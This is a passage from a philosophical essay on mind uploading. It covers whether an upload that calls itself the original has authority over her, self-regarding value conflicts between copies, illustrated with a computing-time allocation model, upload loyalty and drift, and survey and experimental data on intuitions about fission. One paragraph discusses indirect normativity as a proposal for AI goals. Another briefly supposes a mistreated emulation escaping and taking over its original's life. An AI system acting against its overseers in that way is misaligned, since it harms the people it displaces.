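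The possibility that Dai describes is also a problem for the dependence argument. If Mira has never had patience for philosophy, a faithful upload of her won't either, and it may spend centuries designing buildings when it could have been reading. Believing that it is Mira won't make it more patient with philosophy.

Wyeth's preferred view has its own difficulty. As Dai states it, the view includes the claim that reflection converges for each individual, so that each person eventually reaches one set of values. Wyeth isn't sure of this, and guesses that the result depends on a person's surroundings. If so, two uploads of Mira that both call themselves Mira could reflect for a hundred years in different company and reach different values. Neither set would be more truly Mira's, even if one upload insisted more firmly that it was Mira.

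### Whether a changed self can bind the present one

A company that could run uploads quickly could offer to let Mira's upload live through a century of its own time, with good libraries and good companions, while she waited a few weeks. The upload would then tell her what to do about her work. It would know far more than she does, and it might sincerely say that it was Mira. It is less clear whether it would have a mandate to decide for her.

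Philosophers have debated this question using imaginary advisers. On full-information accounts, a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood, in imagination as well as intellectually, her situation and the ways her life might go. Henry Sidgwick suggested the idea, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed it. Rosati (1995) calls these accounts "Ideal Advisor" views. Loeb (1995) finds behind them the intuitions that nothing can be good for a person unless it has some connection with what does or could move her, and that her informed motives improve on her uninformed ones.

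Rosati argues that the accounts lose the connection with what moves a person. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, illustrates the argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, her adviser has to be able to empathise with them. But if the woman herself has no empathy, the adviser's wish that she should be kinder won't move her. She is like somebody who hates chocolate and learns that a chocolate-loving version of herself wants her to order the chocolate pie. The same thing could happen to Mira. A century of leisure might give her upload a capacity for contentment that she doesn't have, and its advice to retire and keep bees would then be good for the upload but not necessarily for Mira.

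Rosati also doubts that a fully informed adviser is possible. To choose between a life of close attention to other people and a life of cheerful obtuseness, the adviser must appreciate both from the inside. Normal people need a certain sort of character to fully appreciate either life. Someone who could appreciate both equally would have to change character to suit each one, and might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. David Sobel had raised related problems the year before, including that an adviser with such wide experience might see our ordinary lives as we would see our own after a serious brain injury.

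Norlin thinks Rosati shows that the adviser is hard to imagine but not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know. If it meant everything this person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account, since she refers to ordinary good conditions in which a person is calm and has the available facts. That seems right, and it suggests a modest use for uploads, because an upload that had spent a quiet month on Mira's question would be much closer to her than one that had spent a century on it.

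Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* defends full-information accounts differently, by counting a person's ideals as part of her motivational system. If Mira already wishes she were more patient, advice from a more patient upload connects to something she cares about now. This defense helps with changes she hopes for, but not with changes she dreads or has never considered.

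Carlsmith gives a more extreme example of this difficulty. He considers the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would care about it after some process of idealisation. The process might give Carlsmith full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This idealised Carlsmith, "galaxy Joe", shows him an ideal world in which patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines, and says that it is kind of like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather make a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a ridiculous mistake.

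Carlsmith doubts that it matters whether galaxy Joe, the idealised self, is still Joe, since psychological continuity or some similar relation could give galaxy Joe his authority even if he isn't the same person. And even if he is numerically the same person, it is no easier to tell whether he has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

Choosing a better procedure may not solve the problem, because somebody has to make that choice. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this brainwashing before she read the novel, but afterwards she would say it had opened her eyes. The adviser's approval of the process that formed it proves very little, because a skilful brainwasher could make people grateful for the brainwashing. Mira could rely on her present attitudes to choose the procedure, but they may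 conflict, and she could be mistaken about them.

This matters for a proposal that would give such a verdict real power. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) suggests defining a machine's goal as whatever values an emulated human would eventually decide on in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources. The machine could reason about the simulation's probable outcome without running it. Christiano didn't consider this an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, only the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

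The proposal is attractive because nobody has to solve the philosophical problems in advance. The simulated person can work on them for as long as it takes. But this does not solve Carlsmith's problem. If the simulated Mira read the egoists' novel in the third year and it made her an egoist, the machine would be working for an egoist. The proposal therefore needs a reason to trust this particular course of reflection. That it started from Mira is a weak reason, since many other courses could also have started from her.

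If Mira asks why she should obey an upload of herself that has thought for a century, "because it is you" is a poor answer. Two uploads from the same scan could return with opposite instructions, each sincerely calling itself Mira, and she couldn't obey both. "Because it knows more" is a better answer, but it makes the upload an expert she can question, and a wise friend could have the same kind of claim on her attention. She might also promise beforehand to do whatever the upload decides. Her consent would then give it authority, though she would be wise to keep the right to withdraw that consent if the upload's thinking seemed to have gone wrong.

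Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as candidate advisers, and he thinks we can choose which to heed. He seems to trust most an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has endless patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it less as he imagines it building a civilisation of ghosts and growing stranger. Mira could apply the same lesson by asking her upload to report after every year of its own time. She could then follow each change and stop the process if she no longer saw the point. This would be slow, and a long series of small steps that each seemed sensible to her could still lead somewhere she would hate.

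Frequent reports would also correct an upload that calls itself Mira and is likely to assume, mistakenly, that it already knows what Mira wants. Wyeth expects that an emulation would drift away from its original over time, so it would have to keep studying her to know her goals. An upload that thinks it is Mira may not see any need to do this, whereas Nell would remember to ask her.

### When reflection ends the identification

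An upload can also reflect on who it is. One that wakes up saying "I am Mira" may read the arguments about branching and decide that it is a descendant of hers, or its values may change until the name no longer seems to fit. After concluding that it wasn't Mira, it would presumably still dislike cruelty and still have to decide how many hours to work. This counts against the dependence argument, which implies that the values the upload used to reach that conclusion would immediately stop being its own, leaving it with nothing to reflect on.

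Nell and Ada both began to reflect, although Nell rejected the identification when she first considered it and Ada never had any Mira to identify with. Their cases count against the weaker claim a defender might make, that identification is necessary only at the start, just as people leave a church using habits of thought they learned there.

The identification is perhaps more likely to end through a change in values. A commenter on Wyeth's post was fairly sure that their self of ten years earlier had held different values, and could imagine that after hundreds of years of such drift a future self would be horrifying and no longer "me". Wyeth replied that we usually endorse the ways our values change, and that he feels protective towards the person he was ten or fifteen years ago. The commenter estimated that this endorsement was about 70 percent tautology, since people value what they now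 value, 20 percent justification after the fact, and 10 percent real agreement by the earlier self.

The point about tautology is good, though the percentages are guesses. A person who asks herself whether her values have improved is judging with the new values. She can't consult her earlier self, only her memory of it, which her later opinions may have influenced. The earlier self's judgment shouldn't always be decisive either. The commenter observed that a child of four or five would want the adult to spend far more money on sweets.

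Uploading would at least make the consultation possible. If the company kept the file from Mira's scan, it could start a fresh upload and introduce it to the one that had been running for a century. The company would need a good reason, since it would be bringing someone into existence to answer a question. The fresh upload might see the old one as a wiser Mira, or it might be appalled and say that the old one was not Mira. The old upload could agree that it had stopped being Mira some time ago and still wonder whether it had been right to give up architecture.

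## What happens to self-regarding values when a mind is copied

The fresh upload and the century-old one would disagree because one of them had changed. But Mira and her upload can come into conflict on the evening of the harmless scan, when they would still answer any questionnaire identically. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) compares such cases to two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but can end up on opposite sides of a war if they live in different countries. Copies whose motto is "everything to me!" are in a similar position, since each wants any gain for herself.

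Philosophers call a value indexical when its content refers to the person who holds it. Mira's wish for her city to have a good concert hall isn't indexical, but her wish to design it is. She and the upload can campaign for the hall together, but they will be rivals when the city chooses an architect, because each wants to design it.

In *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a blogger who writes as Usul expects much the same of his own copy. It could be an ally in any altruistic project, but it might also want his wife, resent the time she spent with him, and feel as entitled to all his belongings as he would.

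A value that includes the word "my" doesn't always put a person and their upload in conflict. Mira wants her daughter to be happy, and if the upload also thinks of the young woman as its daughter, "my daughter" refers to the same person for both of them. But if Mira and the upload each want to be the one she turns to first, they can't both have what they want.

### What "me" can mean

Once there are two minds, "what is good for me" has at least three possible meanings:

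1. **This running mind.** "Me" is whoever is having the thought, so the upload means the upload and the woman at home means herself.
2. **The person in the original body.** Both of them mean the woman at home.
3. **The whole lineage of copies.** Both of them mean everyone who continues the Mira who lay down in the scanner, including the woman at home, the upload and any later copies.

Before the scan, all three referred to the same woman, so Mira never had to choose among them. Studying what she used to want may therefore not reveal which of the three she meant.

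An upload that has re-centred all of Mira's values, as Nell did with the wish to design a concert hall, understands "me" to mean itself, while one that has re-centred none of them understands "me" to mean the woman at home.

A comment on Wei Dai's post *Where do selfish values come from?* suggests which meaning of "me" an upload would start with. A computer may store a pointer, a number that gives the position of some data in a file. The pointer no longer leads to the same data if you copy it to a computer with different files, but it still does if you move the whole computer. If "me" works like a pointer, the scan copies it into a new mind, where it points to the upload, and no re-centring is needed.

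A brain could instead hold a description, such as "the architect who was born in this town on this date", which would still refer to the original person after the brain was copied. Dai notes that nobody is born with a detailed description of herself in her brain. People learn such descriptions later, and the upload will remember Mira's. But a person's reason for wanting a toothache to stop has nothing to do with where she was born. So an upload will probably wake up caring about itself, even if it later decides it ought to care about somebody else.

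Dai also describes an artificial agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If Mira's upload worked this way, it would care equally about both women until the engineer told it which one it was, and then it would stop caring about the woman at home. Dai wonders whether people like this should freeze their present values or rewind them to an earlier point. Rewinding to just before the scan would make the upload care about the whole lineage again. Rewinding to before its first observation would remove its selfishness entirely. Dai isn't sure what to conclude.

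### Dividing the computing time

Suppose the company offers Mira and her upload some spare computing time. Mira would use it to test the lighting in her buildings, and the upload would use it to think for longer each day. They have to choose one of three plans. The numbers are how much each of them would benefit, in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Upload | Mira | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 |
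| B | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The totals differ because plan B lets each of them use the machines when the other needs them least.

If "me" means this running mind, the upload picks plan A and Mira picks plan C, so each would leave the other with nothing. If it means the person in the original body, only Mira's column counts, so both pick plan C. If it means the whole lineage, only the total counts, so both pick plan B.

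When they agree on plan C, the upload turns down a plan that would give it three units and take only one from Mira, and the two of them end up with the smallest total. An upload perfectly devoted to Mira would make this choice every time, which is more than most people would ask of an employee.

Members who care about the whole lineage can also disagree if the number of copies isn't fixed. Armstrong distinguishes agents who want the greatest total wellbeing from those who want the highest average, and describes versions of each that count only their own copies. Suppose the company could start a second upload and give each upload 3 units and Mira 5. Compared with plan B, the total would rise from 9 to 11, but the average would fall from 4.5 to about 3.7. Two members who cared equally about everyone in the lineage could therefore disagree about whether to start the second upload.

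An upload's name for itself doesn't determine which plan it will choose. An upload that says "I am Mira" may want plan A and feel that the house and the daughter were already its own. Nell, who says she is somebody else, may see herself as a guest and suggest plan B because it is fair. So the original Mira might be better off with an upload that doesn't identify with her.

### How much each would have to care

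Most people are neither completely selfish nor completely impartial. People who replied to Usul expected to treat a copy as closer kin than any actual relative. But devoted sisters can still fall out over a house, so we need to know how much a person and their copy must care about each other to avoid such conflicts.

Suppose each of them values her own share plus *w* times the other's. When *w* is 0, each cares only about herself, and when it is 1, she cares about both equally. The plans are then worth:

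- to the upload, 8 for plan A, 3 + 6*w* for plan B and 7*w* for plan C;
- to Mira, 8*w* for plan A, 6 + 3*w* for plan B and 7 for plan C.

The upload prefers plan B to plan A if 3 + 6*w* is more than 8, or *w* is more than 5/6. Mira prefers plan B to plan C if 6 + 3*w* is more than 7, or *w* is more than 1/3. These are the only comparisons that matter as long as neither cares more about the other than about herself. Both therefore prefer plan B only if *w* is more than 5/6.

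The upload has to care more because it has more to give up. If they move from plan A to plan B, it loses five units and Mira gains six. In general, *w* has to exceed the giver's loss divided by the other's gain. The discussion of Dai's post includes an easier case, in which one copy chooses between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy, so *w* only has to be more than 1/2. Two copies could therefore agree in one dispute and fight over the next, even if they care about each other just as much in both.

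They may also come to care less over time. When the upload gives up computing time for Mira, it remembers the sacrifice but doesn't feel the benefit, and this could gradually make it less generous. Suppose that *w* starts at 1 and the upload's concern for Mira falls by 5 per cent in each subjective year, meaning a year as the upload experiences it. After *t* years *w* is 0.95^*t*, and it reaches 5/6 when

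*t* = ln(5/6) / ln(0.95) ≈ 3.55.

They would agree on plan B for about three and a half subjective years. An upload running ten times faster than a human brain would experience those years in about 4.3 calendar months.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured how much an upload would care about its original or how quickly it would stop caring, and the calculation ignores any change in Mira. The result also depends heavily on the options. In the easier case, the same rate of decline would allow about 13.5 subjective years of agreement.

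When the agreement ended, Mira would still prefer plan B. She would think she was offering the same fair deal as before, and the upload would want all the computing time for itself.

### Whether an upload would stay loyal

Wyeth is fairly optimistic about how uploads would treat their originals. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* suggests that only an emulation could fully carry a person's values, and also considers whether an emulation would be enough. Weak upload sufficiency is the claim that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original. Strong upload sufficiency is the claim that the two could agree almost perfectly. Wyeth adds that the emulation could even act as an agent for the wishes the original had before the scan, without giving its own welfare any special weight.

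The weak claim requires only that *w* is more than 0. If *w* were 0.1, plan A would be worth 8 to the upload and plan B would be worth 3.6, so the upload would choose plan A and take all the computing time. But if plan A also killed Mira, and we counted her death as a loss of 100 units, plan A would be worth −2 and the upload would choose plan B. A little concern can therefore be enough to protect Mira's life even if it doesn't get her a fair share of the computing time. Wyeth expects something similar if an emulation became powerful enough to control everything. He thinks it would guard its original carefully and would not let anyone take her apart for her atoms.

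His reasons come mostly from imagining himself in this position. He says he cares about future versions of himself roughly equally, whatever they run on, and thinks this would remain almost as true after he split. As an emulation, he would feel a strong sentimental attachment to the original, and the original would root for the more capable emulation. He already avoids squashing bugs as half-serious practice for not turning against himself.

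Both versions of Wyeth would want to protect the same family and friends, prevent human extinction, and learn whether P = NP, an unsolved problem in computer science. Each would also want to take part in this work himself. Wyeth says it is unclear how far the emulation's involvement would satisfy the original's wish, but guesses that it would "to a substantial degree".

Wyeth may well be right to be optimistic about himself, since he wouldn't much mind whether he or a copy solved the problem. But people who care less about their copies, or more about getting the credit, might find the arrangement much harder. Wyeth accepts this, and believes the strong claim is roughly true for some people but not for everyone.

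He also recognises that bad treatment could turn an emulation against its original. If she forced it to work constantly without reward, it might try to escape and steal her life, which it would remember as its own. Torture could probably make almost any emulation act against its original. Somebody could also run one 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. At that speed, the three and a half subjective years of agreement in the computing-time example would pass in about three hours.

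Even a well-treated emulation would tend to drift. Wyeth suspects that in most circumstances strong sufficiency eventually becomes weak sufficiency, or sometimes something worse. If *w* fell by 5 per cent a year, it would still be about 0.36 after twenty subjective years. The upload would still care about Mira, but it would have wanted plan A for more than sixteen of those years. Periodically restoring it to its original state would prevent this, but only by erasing what it had become.

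### Values that do not transfer

Some values are hard to re-centre on the upload, as Wyeth warned. Suppose Mira wants to run a marathon on her surgically repaired knee. The upload couldn't make this ambition its own, because it has no knee and a simulated marathon would be a different achievement. It could cheer Mira on or give up the ambition.

Re-centring can also succeed for the upload but be bad for the original. If the upload takes over Mira's wish to design the concert hall, it has a good ambition of its own. But Mira still hasn't designed a concert hall, and she now has to compete for the commission with someone who has all her ideas and can work without sleeping.

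Wyeth wrote that a model of him becoming powerful would satisfy his values much more than the rise of some alien thing would. Wei Dai then asked him about people who want to be powerful or clever themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy were. Wyeth's claim is a good reason to prefer a copy to a stranger, but a weaker reason for Mira to have a copy made if she could have no rival instead.

One commenter thought that people endorse their changed values mainly because they now hold them. The same commenter expected a copy running much faster than its original to diverge quickly, partly because the copy would find conversations boring.

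If the commenter is right, the upload's approval of its own changes shouldn't reassure Mira. An upload whose *w* had fallen to 0.8 might not notice anything wrong. It might think it had once been too attached to Mira and had grown up.

Wyeth's affection for his younger self also seems a poor guide to how an upload would treat a living original. A man can think fondly of himself at 25 without having to give the 25-year-old anything, but the woman the upload was copied from is still alive and wants half the machines.

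### Making the copies care about each other

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that someone about to be copied has a selfish reason to prevent conflicts between her copies. Suppose she cares only about her future selves, and about all of them equally. If she makes two copies, her wishes are most likely to be satisfied when the copies care equally about each other.

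The computing-time example shows why. Before the scan, a Mira who cares equally about her two successors wants plan B, because it has the highest total. Selfish successors will choose differently: the upload will pick plan A if it decides, and the woman at home will pick plan C if she does. Either choice makes the total one or two units lower than under plan B. But if each successor cares equally about both of them, they will rank the plans as Mira did before the scan, and it won't matter which of them decides.

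The discussion of Dai's post on selfish values reaches a similar conclusion. An egoist who is about to be copied hopes one copy will give up one unit of pleasure so that the other can have two. But he knows the copy will be an egoist too and will keep the unit. So he has reason to turn himself into some other kind of agent before he is copied.

Dai later listed the underlying problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Indexical values are not reflectively consistent, so a person who has them could have reason, by her own standards, to replace them. Yet people seem to have them. One reply argued that committing in advance to care about one's copies is always sensible, and that not doing so is irrational. It compared the conflict between copies to hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to plan to save next month and then spend the money when next month arrives.

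The comparison works well for Mira before the scan, but less well for the upload afterwards. A person who spends her savings will be poorer later, whereas the upload can choose plan A and never suffer for it. If Mira made no arrangements, the upload would be selfish to choose plan A, but it is hard to see why that would be irrational.

Shulman's argument also depends on Mira's caring equally about both successors. Parfit's view would support this. According to Moore and Gottlieb's summary in *Never forget where you came from*, he holds that a person can have just as much reason for special concern about a copy as about herself, even though the copy isn't her. But Mira may expect to get up from the scanner and go home, and think of the upload mainly as a useful assistant. She would then want it to be devoted to her, so plan C would suit her very well. Philosophers disagree about whether ordinary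 ideas of self-interest can handle such cases. Jacob Ross argues that making sense of fission requires giving up some basic intuitions of everyday ethics, but Noonan rejects his argument in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*.

Even if Mira cares equally about both, they won't necessarily feel that way about each other. Shulman distinguishes "copy-descendants", whom a person will become, from "copy-siblings", who share an ancestor with her. The teletransporter survey question covers only descendants. Someone could be sure that she would survive as her upload, and the upload could still regard the woman at home as a rival.

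Shulman suggests using psychological methods to strengthen the copies' concern for each other, after testing different kinds of education on many emulations. If the company did this only to Mira's upload, the upload would be a less faithful copy, with a generosity that Mira never had. It would be fairer for Mira to undergo the training before the scan, so that she and the upload both started out with this greater concern, though either could still lose it later.

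Mira could also leave everyone's values alone and restrict what her successors can do. Armstrong assumes that a person can commit her future selves to a decision, for example by putting money in escrow or making a public promise, unless they have forgotten the commitment or have different preferences. A promise might not bind an upload that had stopped caring about Mira, but a schedule built into the company's machines could. Mira could have the company lock in plan B before the scan. After four years, the upload might object that a different person agreed to the schedule.

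## Whether sponsors would regard the upload as themselves

Mira could insist on that schedule because she was the customer. A sponsor can regard the upload as herself only if she is the person scanned. When the company is the sponsor, its directors may believe that the upload is Mira, but none of them expects to wake up as the upload.

Sometimes the person being scanned is not the one who funds the scan. A daughter who pays for her dying mother's scan may care more than anyone whether the upload is her mother, but she is asking whether she would recognize her mother in it, not whether she herself would survive. If a bank lends Mira the money for her scan and the upload repays the loan from its wages, Mira can wonder whether she will survive, but the bank only needs to be repaid.

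### Before the scan and after it

Before the scan, a sponsor who pays for her own upload predicts what will happen to her. Afterwards, if she is still alive, she has to decide how to regard a second mind that goes by her name.

Mira can fairly easily believe "I will wake up in the machine" before she is scanned, when the upload exists only in her imagination and she can picture its first morning from the inside. The belief is harder to hold after a harmless scan, when she gets up and goes home. Usul's blog post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* points out that however much the copy is enjoying itself, "you are still just you".

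One commenter on his post was attracted to the theory that only memory links a person's present consciousness to any later one. The commenter thought that, on this theory, someone about to be scanned should expect equal odds of waking up on the couch or in the machine. Yet the commenter fully expected to get up from the couch, and guessed that only the versions that had woken in the machine would start to expect anything else at later scans. Suppose the company scans Mira every year for ten years and starts an upload each time. She has got up from the couch ten times and feels sure that she always will. The tenth upload remembers getting up from the couch nine times and then waking up in the machine. Somebody was bound to end up with Mira's unbroken record, so it is poor evidence against equal odds, but she would probably find it convincing.

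Meeting the upload makes the expectation even harder to keep. Sara Weaver and John Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018) quotes a passage in which Parfit imagines talking to his replica on Mars. It seems clear to him that the replica is someone else, because it feels nothing when he pinches himself and will outlive him by forty years.

Property could also affect Mira's judgement. In a discussion of *A Perfect Resurrection*, one commenter observed that a revived person would legally wake up with the same name, property and debts, and another asked who would control the property if there were two of him. Before the scan, Mira can say that the upload will be her without losing anything. Once it asks for the keys to the house, she could lose half of what she owns by saying so, which gives her a motive to believe it's only a copy. This is a reason to be suspicious of her later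 judgement, but her earlier one isn't neutral either, since she wanted to survive and had paid a lot of money to do so.

An agreement could remove some of this pressure. The economist Robin Hanson, in an article in *Extropy* (1994), imagines a contract lawyer, already an upload, who is deciding whether to have another copy made. To keep the example simple, he supposes that the lawyer keeps everything that can't be duplicated, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts from scratch. If Mira made the same arrangement with her upload, she could more easily share her name with it. She would also have decided in advance that she, rather than the upload, was entitled to keep what they couldn't both have.

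After a destructive scan, no original is left to get up from the couch and find that the prediction has failed, but the prediction could still be false. If the scan killed Mira, she couldn't complain, so the absence of a complaint isn't evidence that she survived as the upload.

A backup is an intermediate case. Usul imagines having his brain scanned, then going rafting on lava and falling in. He doubts that the stored copy would be much consolation as he fell, and compares it to a life insurance policy, which benefits other people. A sponsor could therefore pay for a backup in the belief that it would save her, then stop believing this when she faced death. But another commenter cared mainly that someone with the same memories, values and personality should continue to exist, and a person who had really absorbed that view might be calmer than Usul.

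### What people in the field expect

The 2025 biostasis survey is about the first of these judgements. Between April and June, McKenzie and colleagues invited 46 practitioners, and 22 replied. Respondents gave their view of emulation as a way of reviving "yourself", assuming it was done as well as possible. Sixteen (73 percent) at least leaned towards expecting revival with continuity of experience, including thirteen who mostly or fully expected it. Five (23 percent) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be such a revival, and one was unsure.

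Twenty-two people is a small sample, and McKenzie and colleagues found them through the speakers at a biostasis conference and through their own professional networks. They acknowledge that people who chose this field, and may depend on it for a living, are likely to be optimistic about it. Respondents who would never want biostasis themselves could answer as they imagined someone they knew would, so some answers may be guesses about another person's views. They also mention a survey of cryonicists, people who want their bodies or brains frozen after death, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. The figures for both groups are well above the 27.5 percent of philosophers who chose survival in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, though the three groups answered different questions.

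Even a much larger survey of this kind would not tell us how a living sponsor would feel about her upload. Biostasis begins after legal death, so people who hope for revival don't expect to be alive at the same time as their uploads. People who agree that emulation is revival may also disagree about copies. McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose deletion would be a death, while others think deleting a branch could be acceptable as long as the memories persist. A sponsor who holds the second view might be calm about letting the company delete her upload, or surprisingly calm about her own death.

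### Experiments on splitting and copying

Philosophers often assume that hardly anyone would say one person was in two places at once. Weaver and Turri tested this in six online experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 100 participants read about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter on Earth in the year 2450. In both versions of the story, a figure steps out on Venus, where Derek's wife hugs him. Half the participants read that Derek's mother, on Mars, greets someone delivering her medicine. The other half read that a figure also steps out on Mars and hugs her.

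In the version with two figures, 70 percent said that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother. When asked where Derek was at the end, 56 percent ticked both planets, compared with 2 percent in the version with one figure. In a later experiment with 154 participants, one figure fetched Derek's shirt from Venus and the other fetched his trousers from Mars, after a stay of a second, an hour or a week. Overall, 77 percent placed Derek on both planets, and the length of the stay made no difference. In another experiment, most people still placed him on both when one figure gained five pounds and the other lost five.

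These results are strong evidence that ordinary people don't find it absurd for someone to be in two places at once, but they are less helpful for Mira's case. Both figures in the first story had just arrived, and Derek's house on Earth was empty, so nobody had stayed behind who could claim to be the original. The two figures never met or wanted the same thing. Weaver and Turri also left to future work the question of what people would say if the two developed different beliefs and preferences, as Mira and her upload soon would.

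The participants were judging a stranger. Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, asked people to imagine that the split was happening to them. In their first study, 704 Americans read that a hyperspace accident was about to turn them into two people, A and B. Five things would be divided between the two:

- body and appearance;
- personality and psychology;
- memory and knowledge;
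- friends;
- possessions.

Whatever A or B didn't inherit from the participant came from a random stranger of the same age and gender. The five things could be divided in 32 ways, and each participant saw one. Before the split, participants had to share $100,000 in compensation between A and B, which gave Woike and colleagues a rough measure of which successor they regarded as themselves.

Participants gave significantly more money to whoever would have their personality, and to whoever would have their memories. Who got the body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. When personality and memory went to different people, more than half of the participants divided the money roughly equally. On average, participants leaned towards saying they had survived the accident, but against saying they were the same person before and after it. They were sharply divided over whether they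 had become two people, with more of them strongly disagreeing than strongly agreeing.

The result suggests that many people would expect to go where their minds went, which could help a company sell uploads. But friends and possessions mattered little to people looking ahead to the split, and Mira and her upload would have to share them afterwards. Nobody in the accident scenario was in the position of the woman who goes home to make supper either, because participants read that they would no longer exist in their present state.

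### How much to trust an imagined case

Nichols and Bruno, in *Intuitions about personal identity*, found that the way a case is framed affects whether people think someone's psychology must persist for them to survive. When asked in general terms what survival requires, people tended to mention psychological characteristics. In one concrete case, where a patient called Jim had his brain moved to another body, participants judged that he was still Jim if his memories came with him, but not if they had been erased. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* points out that if people judge in one case that the same body is enough for survival and in another that the same psychology is necessary, the judgements can't both be right, and a cognitive bias may be responsible for at least one of them.

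The phrase "same person" is also ambiguous. *One—But Not the Same* discusses a man who changes greatly between boyhood and old age. We may hesitate to call him the same person, but we treat him as one man by using "he" throughout the story. So a participant who says that someone is no longer the same person may mean only that he has changed a great deal. Most participants in the Derek experiments probably did mean that one man was on two planets, because they answered questions about where he was. But they didn't have to decide which of the two should get his salary.

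Woike and colleagues point out further problems with their results. Some participants may have shared the money equally because it seemed fair, and being asked to divide it may have led participants to think that both successors had a claim. No real money was at stake either. In a second study, with 821 people, the researchers replaced the sharing task with an all-or-nothing decision about an inheritance. Across the two studies, most people still based their decisions on memory, personality and psychology. The sharing task is therefore less likely to have produced the pattern, but the inheritance was imaginary too.

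Experiments like these can show which theories of identity people find natural, but not whether those theories are true. They are also weak evidence of how someone would treat an upload they spoke with every day.

### Why the first sponsors would agree with their uploads

Whatever the public thinks, the first people to pay for their own uploads will not be a random sample of it.

1. People who think that uploading is survival are more likely to volunteer for a destructive scan than people who think it is death.
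2. So believers in survival will be more common among early volunteers than among the public.
3. A faithful upload begins with its original's opinion on the question.
4. So early uploads will agree with the people who paid for them, more often than the public does, that uploading is survival.

Volunteers could be much more likely than other people to think that uploading is survival. Suppose that 3,000 people in a town of 10,000 think so. If 10 percent of them volunteer and only 1 percent of the others do, there will be 300 believers and 70 doubters, so believers will be 81 percent of the volunteers, compared with 30 percent of the town. If the scan is harmless, doubters have much less to fear and may simply want an assistant. If 5 percent of them volunteer, believers will be only 46 percent of the volunteers.

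People who are dying might also volunteer without much faith in the procedure, since a small chance of survival is better than none. Some early uploads may not have volunteered at all. Hanson suggested that many of the first might be cryonics patients, if it were easier to get legal permission to experiment on their brains. Judging by the survey of cryonicists, about half of these patients might not have expected an emulation to be them. A company that began with frozen brains could therefore have many uploads of people like Tomas, who thought a copy of him would be somebody else.

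An outsider who pays for an upload also helps select who is uploaded. Hanson assumes that computers become powerful enough to run a brain before anybody knows how to program human-level intelligence. An upload with crude artificial eyes and fingers could then earn a living by writing novels or doing mathematics, and with better equipment it could do most other jobs. Some people would accept scanning even if it destroyed their brains, so investors could make a lot of money by funding them.

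The investors would want candidates who were likely to repay their loans. Hanson thinks they would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would value life even when it was hard and would work for low wages. He also expects attitudes to death to matter. Suppose an upload can copy itself for a risky venture that will probably fail, leaving the copy without money or hardware. Some uploads would refuse because they regard this as dying. Others would think it hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since only the copy's experiences since it was made would be lost. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail, because uploads that hold it can take profitable risks that the others refuse.

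So investors could end up favouring people who see their copies as themselves, even if the investors had no opinion about identity. But they wouldn't always need to. Nell, who says she is a new person, might be an equally good borrower if she enjoyed the work and paid on time. An investor needs somebody willing to be copied and to take on the debt, and people could be willing for reasons other than believing they will survive.

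Copying would then multiply the opinions of the people who were uploaded. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all the jobs. If a pollster found that nearly every upload believed that people survive uploading, the poll might have counted the views of a few dozen unusual people billions of times. It would also leave out the doubters who declined to be uploaded and any who died in the scanner.

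The argument about investors depends on human minds remaining worth the expense of uploading. If artificial intelligence can do the same work more cheaply, as Hanson allows it eventually might, the money for uploads will have to come mostly from people who want to survive or want somebody they love to survive. Whether people believe that an upload survives as the original person would then have more effect on who gets uploaded.

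### Identity as something a community keeps up

Other people would also influence whether the sponsor regards the upload as herself. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human ('Mind Uploading')*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construction. They distinguish two ways society can construct something. People make a wristwatch, but it would still be a wristwatch if their society collapsed. A prime minister holds office only as long as people accept the procedure that put her there. Bamford and Danaher think a person's sense of who she is mostly resembles the watch, because other people help to form it. Her roles, rights and duties mostly resemble the office, because they last only as long as other people accept them.

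Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists believe that each Dalai Lama is the reincarnation of the one before. After his death, searchers look for any letter he left and for a child who talks about the previous life or recognises the dead man's belongings and friends. If they can't decide between several children, they may use divination with balls of dough. Searchers recognised the fourteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1935, when he was two, and disciples of his predecessor then brought him up in the tradition. Bamford and Danaher, who don't believe in reincarnation, think that a child raised in this way takes in stories of the dead man's life as memories and learns to behave as people expect, so that his behaviour seems to confirm the searchers' choice.

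They compare the dead monk to the person scanned and the child to the upload. Whether an upload believes that it is Mira, and whether society accepts that it is, would depend on similar support. They expect people to accept an upload more readily if it has more of the person's memories, looks and moves as she did, starts running without a long gap, and changes only gradually. They also point out that supporters of uploading could work on public acceptance as well as on the technology, so a company could spend its budget on persuading customers' families to stay in touch with the uploads or on better scanners.

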